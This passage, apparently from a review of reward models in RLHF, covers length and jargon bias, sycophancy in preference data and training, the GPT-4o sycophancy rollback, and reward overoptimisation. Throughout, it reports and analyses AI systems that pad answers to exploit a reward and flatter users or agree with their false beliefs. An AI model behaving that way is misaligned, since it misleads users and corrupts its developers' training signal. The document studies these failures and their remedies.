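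The conflicting results may partly reflect who supplied the labels, since Reddit voters, trained annotators and language models have different preferences. They may also partly reflect who wrote the texts, since people wrote LitBench's stories and machines wrote WritingPreferenceBench's. These differences can't fully explain the conflict, because the 81.8% model and o3 judged the same machine-written texts against the same human labels, and both reasoned before judging.

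How a model learns to reason seems to matter more. In LitBench and in Liu and colleagues' study, judges trained to imitate other models' reasons did worse. An imitated explanation may sound right but be unrelated to why readers chose a text, whereas a judge trained by reinforcement can keep whatever reasoning leads it to the labelled verdict. Yet Alibaba's two generative judges, both trained by reinforcement, had opposite results when compared with scalar models. There is fairly good evidence that learning to imitate other models' reasons can make a judge worse. It is still unclear whether reasoning learned by reinforcement helps with literary judgement, and the 81.8% alone does not show that it does.

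### Do the stated reasons drive the score?

Even when a judge reaches the right verdict, the reasons it writes may not be what led to it. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) first had DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, rate 30 texts ranging from Toni Morrison's writing to anonymous forum posts. Its reasoning focused on craft, depth and a distinctive voice, and often cited precise vocabulary as a strength of the best texts.

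To test these criteria, Moëll took five famous passages and weakened one feature at a time. The vocabulary version of Morrison's *Beloved*, for example, replaces "spiteful" with "mean" and "venom" with "anger". The structure versions break up complex sentences. DeepSeek R1 scored every version on a scale of 1 to 10 in five separate runs, and QwQ, a second reasoning model, scored each version once.

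| Change to the passage | Average loss, DeepSeek R1 | Average loss, QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Less imagery | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Uniform short sentences | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Generic voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Simpler sentence structure | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of these together | 5.64 | 3.80 |

On average, structure and voice mattered about as much as the model's reasoning implied, but vocabulary mattered far less. The effects varied widely between authors. A generic voice lowered Virginia Woolf's score by 5.7 points and George Orwell's by only 0.4.

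Some of the difference in the losses is to be expected, however, because breaking up a passage's sentences alters nearly every line, while swapping a few words leaves most of it intact. Human readers might also care little about the simpler words, and Moëll had no human ratings to compare with the models' scores. DeepSeek R1 named the author or the work for four of the five literary texts in the first experiment, and a model that recognizes *Beloved* may keep its score high despite a plainer word. New passages in the style of famous authors scored 1.5 points lower than the originals, but they were probably worse as well as less familiar.

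Five passages are too few to give reliable weights for each feature. But the study shows why a developer shouldn't rely on a judge's explanations to find out what the judge rewards. Changing one feature of a text and scoring it again tests this directly, and also works on a scalar reward model.

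## Why do reward models favour length, lists and jargon?

Better answers are often longer because they include another example, a step that a shorter answer leaves out, or a reply to an objection. Raters therefore choose the longer answer somewhat more often. A reward model learns to predict those choices, and word count is a much easier pattern to learn than whether a reply to an objection works. The model can then give higher scores to longer answers even when the extra words add nothing.

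Suppose a reward model has learned to add 0.002 to the score for every word. Two essays make the same case equally well, but one contains 300 words of padding. Its score is 0.6 higher, and sigmoid(0.6) is about 0.65, so the model predicts that 65% of readers will prefer the padded essay, when at most half would. Best-of-N selects the highest-scoring response, however small the gap, so it picks the padded essay every time. A policy trained with this reward model learns to pad because padding raises its reward.

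### The early evidence

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the benefit of RLHF came from longer answers. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preference pairs: human ratings of answers to web questions, upvotes on the technical forum Stack Exchange, and machine-written conversations with automatic labels.

| | Web questions | Stack Exchange | Conversations |
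|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that favour the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the starting model, length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

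For the fourth row, the researchers sorted responses into 20-token length bands and compared rewards only within each band. On web questions, almost all the gain came from moving into longer bands. The Stack Exchange answers were already close to the length limit before training, which probably explains the higher share there.

The last row comes from a reward that measured only how close a response was to a target length. The LLM judges that decided the wins may favour length too, but that can't fully explain the result. On web questions, the policy trained for length averaged 118 tokens per response and won 56% of its comparisons. Picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens but won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy lengthened its answers with description instead.

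The labels favoured longer responses only slightly, but the reward model's scores correlated strongly with length. The researchers tracked the model's prediction for each pair during training. Most predictions stayed uncertain. The confident ones mostly favoured the longer response, and the great majority of confident mistakes were on pairs where the label favoured the shorter one. The model had apparently learned to rely on length from a small number of easy pairs.

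Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found the same pattern in the scores of 4,000 responses and tried to remove it by training two models side by side. One was small, learned fast and received its input with random noise added, so it could pick up little except length. Because the small model already accounted for length, training pushed the large model less towards learning that pattern. The researchers trained the policy using only the large model's scores, which varied much less with length.

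### Newer reward models

Length bias persists in recent work. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary reward model on a widely used set of chat preferences. The model agreed with 81% of the labels when the preferred response was longer and 48% when it was shorter. They also fitted a curve of score against length. The score rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off, in some cases falling slightly. The fixed amount per word in the example above is therefore a simplification, and padding seems to help short answers most.

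*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that all five models it analyses favour the longer text, on a task with pairs of scenarios about 15 words long. One extra token raised a text's chance of being chosen from 50% to roughly 52% or 53%. But correcting for length changed the models' accuracy by at most three percentage points, because the two scenarios in a pair were nearly equal in length. A test with pairs of similar length can easily miss a length bias that would matter in training. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a more revealing test, built from public votes in which people rejected the longer or more heavily formatted response.

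Some newer reward models are biased against length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school maths problems with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded correct answer. The padded answers averaged 477 words and the concise ones 171. A model with no length bias would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was concise or padded. A model from 2023 chose the concise correct answer no more often than chance, but usually chose the padded one. Several leading newer models penalised padding so heavily that they sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity and apparently overcorrected.

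Length is one of several surface cues that bias reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type and word overlap.

### Rewriting answers to change one feature

To separate the effects of such cues, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made pairs that differ mainly in one feature and asked people which version they preferred. They used 100 questions for each of five features. For a question about the benefits of exercise, the changes look like this:

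- **Length.** The answer makes the same points in many more words.
- **Structure.** A sentence with three benefits becomes a numbered list.
- **Jargon.** "Healthy blood pressure" becomes "hemodynamic homeostasis".
- **Sycophancy.** The answer praises the user's insightful question and agrees with its framing.
- **Vagueness.** Many general claims replace a few specific ones.

GPT-4o first rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. The sycophancy questions all expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and the vagueness questions were about language research. Three crowdworkers judged each pair, except for the vagueness pairs, which three of the researchers judged.

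Four reward models trained on the same public data collection disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, and in over 50% of cases for vagueness and jargon. The reward models chose the longer version in 60% of pairs, while people chose it in 34%. The models chose the version with more jargon in 48% of pairs, and people in 21%. On average, the presence of a feature such as jargon correlated at +0.36 with the models' choices and at −0.12 with people's.

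Lists were an exception. The reward models chose the list in 89.5% of pairs, people chose it about as often, and the models and people disagreed in only about 15% of cases. A preference for a particular form is therefore not always an error. However, the questions were short, and a list of health benefits is easy to scan. The experiment did not include short stories or persuasive essays, where readers may well object to a numbered list.

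The sycophancy results depend on the type of model. People chose the more agreeable answer about half the time, and the reward models chose it at roughly the same rate. Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it in about 75–85% of pairs. The reward models still disagreed with people on 41% of these pairs, because they chose the agreeable answer on different questions.

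The human labels were noisy for some features. Bharadwaj and colleagues score agreement as 100% for a unanimous vote and 67% for a two-to-one vote, so three raters choosing at random would average 75%. The actual raters reached 72% for length and 74% for sycophancy, so even an excellent model would often disagree with the majority on those pairs. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 86%, but those raters knew what the experiment was testing.

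The training data help to explain the preference for jargon. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response contained jargon, that response won 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, where jargon was the main difference, the response with jargon won only 21% of the time. Technical terms in ordinary answers probably tend to come with expertise, and the ordinary pairs used for training don't show whether raters liked the terms or the expertise.

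### Penalties and balanced data

The simplest remedy for length bias is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each token. When Singhal and colleagues tried a length penalty, training failed to raise the reward on two of their three datasets. On the third, responses shrank from 94 tokens to 72 and won 44% of comparisons with the ordinary policy's responses.

A length penalty can also make a policy worse in a way that nobody is measuring. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model using a current reward model and length penalties of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. Answers averaged 204 tokens with no penalty and 170 with the largest. But the policy's stated confidence was also higher with the largest penalty (0.84, compared with 0.80), while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, was lower (0.41, compared with 0.56). Multiple-choice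 accuracy did not change. Training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy where they had started, so the penalty caused both changes.

Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages expressions of doubt because they add words, and reward models already score them lower. Fein and colleagues had found that their models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. The length-penalty experiment doesn't establish that overconfidence caused the factual errors, since shorter answers may also have lost useful reasoning.

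Developers can instead balance the training pairs by length, as LitBench did. Singhal and colleagues had mixed results with this. On Stack Exchange, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model and beat the ordinary policy in 57% of comparisons. On web questions, the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, so it had learned almost nothing without length. On the conversations, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

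Adding data worked better for the reward model. The researchers made extra pairs in which an answer to the right question ranked above an answer to a different question. This cut the correlation with length on web questions from 0.72 to 0.35 and did not reduce accuracy on any of the three datasets.

### Subtracting the length effect

Zhao and colleagues train a small network to predict the reward from length alone. They then train the reward model to fit the preference labels while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. They alternate between training the two networks so that the small one can learn any length effect that remains. The results below are for reward models built on Gemma 2. ODIN, an earlier method, gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality.

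| Method | All pairs | Preferred response longer | Preferred response shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Length penalty | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| ODIN | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| Fitted length effect | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

Overall accuracy hardly differs between the methods, so it would be a poor basis for choosing one. With best-of-8 selection, the fitted version raised the length-corrected win rate from 62.9% to 66.7% and cut the average response from 179 tokens to 123. GPT-4 judged these comparisons.

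A length correction fitted across many prompts can still leave a length bias within each prompt. Lamparth and colleagues retested another published method, which estimates the length effect from responses of similar length and subtracts it. On the AlpacaEval requests, the method reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N compares responses to the same prompt, and within prompts four of the five corrected reward models favoured shorter responses. On maths problems, all five favoured longer ones, and for one model the accuracy of the selected answers fell by 3.6 points. Zhao and colleagues' method also works on batches of mixed prompts, so it may have the same weakness.

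Fein and colleagues correct the reward model's internal activations, the numbers from which it computes the score. They average the activations for padded and for concise correct answers, take the difference as a direction p, and remove the part of each new activation h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (p·h)p

This narrowed the gap between padded and concise answers in the older model that rewarded padding and in the newer ones that penalised it, without significantly lowering accuracy on a general benchmark. In the retest by Lamparth and colleagues, the method improved results for four of the five reward models but worsened them for the fifth.

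### Causal regularisation

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from the idea that changing only a response's length should not change its score. They have no pairs of responses that differ only in length, so they enforce a weaker condition. They sort responses into bins by length and add a term to the training loss that penalises differences in the distribution of scores between bins. Their policies achieved a better trade-off between length and win rate than policies trained with a length penalty.

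This condition is too strict if longer responses really are better on average, because it forces long and short responses to have similar scores. The researchers therefore also tried a conditional version, which compares chosen responses only with other chosen responses, and rejected responses only with other rejected responses. Longer responses can still score higher overall if raters chose them more often.

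The clearest numerical result concerns sycophancy. Wang and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response in 80% of their training pairs and to the rejected response in the other 20%. After ordinary training, the policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled responses for 92.7% of test prompts. The first version of the method reduced that share to 62.6% and the conditional version to 19.8%. Because the bias was a single fixed phrase and the user's suggested answer in these prompts was correct, the test shows that the method can remove a verbal habit, but not that it makes answers more truthful.

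### Counterfactual training pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues used their rewriting method to make new training data. They took existing pairs in which neither response had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected response, and kept the label. Training on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, while scores on a general benchmark hardly changed.

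| Feature | Change in how often models chose it (points) | Change in disagreement with people (points) | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The gain comes almost entirely from vagueness and jargon; the intervals for the other three features include zero. After training, the models chose longer answers much less often but agreed with people only slightly more, so training reduced their preference for length without making them much better at identifying when length was useful. The method probably did some harm on lists, because every new pair trained the models to reject them even though people liked them.

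### When removing length removes quality

Suppose an essay on closing the high street gains a 300-word section that answers the objection about deliveries, and 69% of readers prefer the longer version. That corresponds to a score gap of 0.8. A correction of 0.002 per word subtracts 0.6, which reduces the gap to 0.2, so the corrected model predicts that only 55% will prefer the longer version. A correction that depends only on word count subtracts the same 0.6 for this section as for the 300 words of padding in the first example, where it would be exactly right.

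The risk is greatest when the extra words are necessary, as in explanations, arguments that must address objections, and answers to requests for detail. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences may depend on length, since readers often rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones. In such cases, a reward model whose scores don't correlate with length is probably wrong. The risk is smaller when two responses have the same content, or when the prompt sets a narrow word limit.

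Length can also be correlated with sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After controlling for model and prompt, they found that responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. Rewarding brevity could therefore make a policy more likely to tell people they did nothing wrong, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the length-penalty experiment.

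Scores on a fixed set of pairs can't reveal such side effects, because the policy may come to produce responses unlike any in the set. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out side effects. They recommend using the corrected reward for best-of-N or a short training run with at least two starting models, then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in the responses.

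## Why do reward models favour agreement and flattery?

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. It can begin when a rater shares the user's mistake or finds the supportive answer more pleasant to read. If enough raters choose answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement higher, and a policy trained on that score agrees more often. Researchers have mostly found small preferences for agreement among raters, but training can turn a small preference into a large change in behaviour.

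### Agreement in the preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the first systematic evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 preference pairs from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A regression then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred when the other features were equal.

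Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which response raters preferred, though raters also favoured truthful responses. No single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Together, the features predicted 71.3% of choices in new pairs of responses, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

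However, agreement is often the right response, such as when a user says that Paris is in France. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how agreeable each response was, for three collections including Anthropic's. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

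| Collection | Preferred response more agreeable | Preferred response less agreeable | Gap for valid factual claims (points) | Gap for invalid moral claims (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 24.9% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena, votes on a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

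In the remaining pairs, the two responses were equally agreeable. In two of the collections, raters favoured agreement mainly where it was appropriate, which weakens the claim that raters simply like flattery. Chatbot Arena's voters, however, favoured agreement even more strongly when the user's moral claim was invalid. Unlike the regression results, these gaps are not adjusted for other qualities of the responses, so they may be larger or smaller than the effect of agreement itself.

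### What the Claude 2 reward model preferred

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each prompt they generated 4,096 sycophantic answers and kept the one that another reward model scored highest, so the answers they kept were unusually convincing.

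The Claude 2 reward model scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. This is probably partly a preference for detail, because the bare corrections gave no explanation. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also preferred the explained correction overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The crowdworkers were not the users in the prompts, so the answers weren't flattering them. They probably couldn't always tell which answer was true.

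Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Using it to choose the best of up to 32 responses made the policy less likely to accept a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat mistakes about who wrote a poem and to give kinder feedback on work the user liked. We therefore can't predict whether training will increase sycophancy from a preference for agreement in some comparisons.

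### When training increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out the condition under which it does. They start from the idealised policy described earlier, for which training multiplies each response's base probability by exp(β · r), where r is the response's reward, and then rescales. Here β is the inverse of the penalty strength in the earlier examples, so a larger β means a weaker penalty.

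Let A be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, exp(β · r)) / Z

where Z is the average weight over the base policy's responses. The covariance is positive if agreeing responses have larger weights, on average, than the others. Training increases agreement if the covariance is positive and reduces it if the covariance is negative.

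Suppose 40% of the base policy's responses agree with a false belief, and every agreeing response scores 1 while every correction scores 0. At β = 1, agreeing responses have a weight of e, or 2.72, and corrections a weight of 1. The trained policy then agrees with probability

(0.4 × 2.72) / (0.4 × 2.72 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.64

At β = 2, the weight rises to 7.39 and the probability of an agreeing response to 83%. Best-of-N selection has a similar effect, because it picks an agreeing response whenever at least one of the N responses agrees. That happens 64% of the time with two responses and 87% with four.

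The effect also depends on how often the base policy already agrees with the false belief. If it agrees only 2% of the time, the same reward at β = 1 raises this to just 5%, because a policy that consistently gives the correct answer has little agreement to amplify.

In practice, responses of the same kind get different scores, and a few very high ones can decide the outcome. Suppose all corrections score 1, while agreeing responses score 0 nine times in ten and 5 the tenth time. Agreement now scores lower on average, 0.5 against 1. At β = 0.1, training reduces agreement slightly, from 40% to 39%. At β = 1, the rare high scores raise it to 79%. A developer who checks only the average scores would expect agreement to fall in both cases.

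### From raters' choices to the reward

Whether raters' choices produce such a reward depends only on comparisons between an agreeing response and a correction. For each such pair, let p be the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing response, so the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). Shapira and colleagues show that if these log-odds are positive on average, the learned reward is higher on average for agreement than for correction. The 1-point gap in the first example corresponds to raters who prefer agreement 73% of the time.

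This result is exact if the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model. Otherwise, it holds only if the bias is large enough to outweigh the errors in the fit. The average log-odds can also favour correction even when most votes favour agreement, because a few corrections that nearly everyone prefers can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement. For example, if agreement wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth, it wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds are about −0.09.

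A weak KL penalty magnifies this bias, as it does any majority preference. When one response in an Anthropic pair was more agreeable, raters preferred it 59% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.35. If the same gap held for false beliefs, a policy that started at 40% agreement would reach about 80% at β = 5. The table above suggests that the gap for false beliefs is often smaller, and it may be negative in Community Alignment.

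Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers. That person is likely to share the mistake in the prompt, while an independent rater may not. The researchers didn't test this, but it would matter for any reward based on user feedback.

Their experiments used factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing responses and 64 corrections, then scored them with three open reward models of 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As the theory predicts, increasing N in best-of-N selection increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

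The 30–40% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. The researchers produced the two sets of responses by instructing a model either to support the user or to put accuracy first, and these instructions also change the tone. Some reward models may have rewarded the encouraging tone rather than the agreement. A few prompts also contain no mistake to correct. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

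### A penalty for agreement

The same analysis gives a correction. On prompts with a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing response:

λ = (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀)

where m₁ is the average of exp(β · r) among the base policy's agreeing responses and m₀ is the average among the rest. If the formula gives a negative number, there is no penalty. In the first example λ is exactly 1, and agreement returns to 40%. In the example with rare high scores, λ is 1.76 at β = 1, even though agreement scores lower on average. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies that agree no more often than the base policy, this one stays closest to the ordinary trained policy, as measured by KL divergence.

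They did not train a policy with the penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward. A practical version needs a program that detects agreement, and a policy trained against that program may learn to agree in ways it does not detect. For instance, the policy could avoid saying "you're right" but mention only the evidence on the user's side.

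The penalty also doesn't lower the starting rate. A policy that agreed with 40% of false beliefs before training will still do so afterwards, and the starting rate can be high. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training for three families of open models, using three benchmarks. After the models had learned from example conversations, but before any preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

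The preference training in this study used direct preference optimisation or a close variant, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The results therefore don't show what happens when training strongly optimises a policy against a learned reward. The example conversations may also reflect earlier preference training, because developers often use existing models to write them. OLMo 3's agreement with the user's opinions rose most in a later stage that used verifiable rewards, from 82% to 93%, so replacing the learned reward with a checker doesn't necessarily prevent sycophancy.

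### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable answers. These ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect the bias to be strongest in that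 situation.

OpenAI's usual evaluations before launch looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they hadn't specifically identified sycophancy, and the company had no launch test for it. OpenAI went ahead with the launch because of the positive signals from users. Those signals were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the company's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures. A model trained to earn such ratings could do well in the test for the same reason that it was sycophantic.

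OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the model's sycophancy was clear, and OpenAI changed its standing instructions that night as a stopgap. On Monday the company began returning users to the previous version, which took about a day. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B test results are good. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

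Neither account gives the weight of the thumbs signal, describes what the primary reward signal measured, or reports how sycophantic the model was before and after the update. Neither includes an experiment that removes one change at a time. The explanation is plausible and fits the theory, but outsiders can't check whether the thumbs signal alone would have caused the problem.

### Praise for a user's own essay

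When a user claims that muscle turns into fat, a developer can look up the answer and label agreement as a mistake. But when a user asks for feedback on her essay, the developer can't look up whether "this is a powerful argument" is flattery or a fair comment.

Sharma and colleagues asked five AI assistants to comment on arguments, poems and maths solutions, keeping each text the same and changing what the user said about it. The user claimed to like the text, dislike it, have written it or not have written it. The assistants gave more positive feedback when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative feedback when the user disliked it. The text's quality can't explain the difference, because the text hadn't changed. However, this test would not detect an assistant that overpraises everyone equally.

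Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, try to measure overpraise directly. They estimate how much praise a response contains and subtract the amount the user deserves:

deserved praise = α · sigmoid(b + c · (quality − expected ability))

Quality is the score of the user's contribution, expected ability is the score expected of that user, and α, b and c are constants fitted to human judgements. So warm praise for a simple sum is fine for a five-year-old but excessive for an engineer. The table shows the share of responses with excessive praise.

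| Model | All tasks | Moral reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 29.0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.3% | 67.7% |

On chemistry questions, the figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was only 0.3%. In one moral reasoning task, a therapist offered little more than "being there seems better than walking away", and the model called this a nuanced answer that most people wouldn't reach naturally. The contrast suggests that models overpraise most when answers can't be checked, which is a problem for feedback on essays. But some of the difference may come from the method, because the measure adds up the praise in every sentence, and a long discussion of a moral question has more room for praise than a chemistry answer.

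People also disagree about how much praise is too much. Two schoolteachers, each with over 30 years' experience, agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.58 and with the researchers at an average of 0.45. If one response had excessive praise and another didn't, GPT-5.4 used as a plain LLM judge would rank them correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 92% for the fitted measure. The fitted measure had the advantage of learning from the researchers' own labels, but the gap is still a reason not to rely on a general judge to notice flattery.

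An agreement penalty is hard to apply here because, to penalise only undeserved praise, the developer needs an estimate of the essay's quality, which the reward model was supposed to provide. Vennemeyer and colleagues take that estimate from existing answer keys and rubrics, but an ordinary user's essay has neither. A penalty on all praise would also discourage the policy from telling the shopkeeper that her example is vivid, which may be true and useful to her.

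Rewarding what flattering feedback tends to leave out is more practical. A rubric can give marks for naming the most serious objection that an essay fails to answer. The shopkeeper's essay ignores disabled drivers, so feedback that praises her example but never mentions this gap would lose those marks, even if every compliment were fair. The judge still has to decide which objection is the most serious, but that is a narrower question than whether the essay is good.

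### Rubrics and other remedies

A rubric can reward flattery, depending on its wording. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small model against each rubric, and against a second rubric that favoured the opposite value.

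After 1,000 training steps, the models trained for these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for the opposite rubrics and 37.9% for a neutral judge. The gap between the paired rubrics grew steadily from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3 points, which is still small given that the researchers had picked 20 values that seemed likely to cause the problem. With 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Developers should therefore check rubrics that mention support or empathy, but such words don't make a policy much more sycophantic by themselves.

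Some remedies change the reward model's input or its training data. When Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers before the conversation being scored, the Claude 2 reward model selected less sycophantic responses. This takes almost no effort, but the reward model still did much worse than an ideal judge that always prefers the truth. Training on counterfactual pairs helped with jargon and vagueness but did not clearly reduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest balancing preference data so that it contains enough cases in which the user needs correcting, though they didn't train a model on such data.

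*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) replaces the usual reward with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule from survey research that favours answers that are more common than people predicted. The paper reports less sycophancy, and its experiments suggest that the improvement comes from giving rarer answers a higher reward. That could help when most of a policy's answers are sycophantic. It is riskier for essay feedback, because an unusual verdict isn't necessarily more accurate.

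Developers can also limit what the policy knows about the user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. An assistant that remembers the shopkeeper's business and her views on the high street could leave out that profile when she asks for criticism of her essay.

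## What happens when a model is optimised hard against the score?

Early in training, a reward model's score and the true quality of the text usually rise together. If training continues, the score keeps rising, but quality levels off and then often falls. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

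### The curves from 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality rises and then falls as a policy is optimised against a reward model. Tracking quality throughout training would have required far too many human labels, so they replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and tracked the gold model's scores for the policy's responses.

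They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-N the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, and the gold score follows

gold score = d(a − bd)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The gain, ad, is larger at first, but the loss, bd², grows faster. The gold score reaches its maximum of a²/(4b) at d = a/(2b), where the slope, a − 2bd, is zero.

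If a is 0.8 and b is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2, which takes about 147 responses per prompt. In the table, the original policy's average is 0 and the unit is one standard deviation of the gold score.

| N | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

Choosing from 16 responses gives 90% of the possible gain, and choosing from 60,000 works about as well as choosing from four. The smaller reward model's score would increase with each row of the table, so a developer who looked only at that score would pick the last row.

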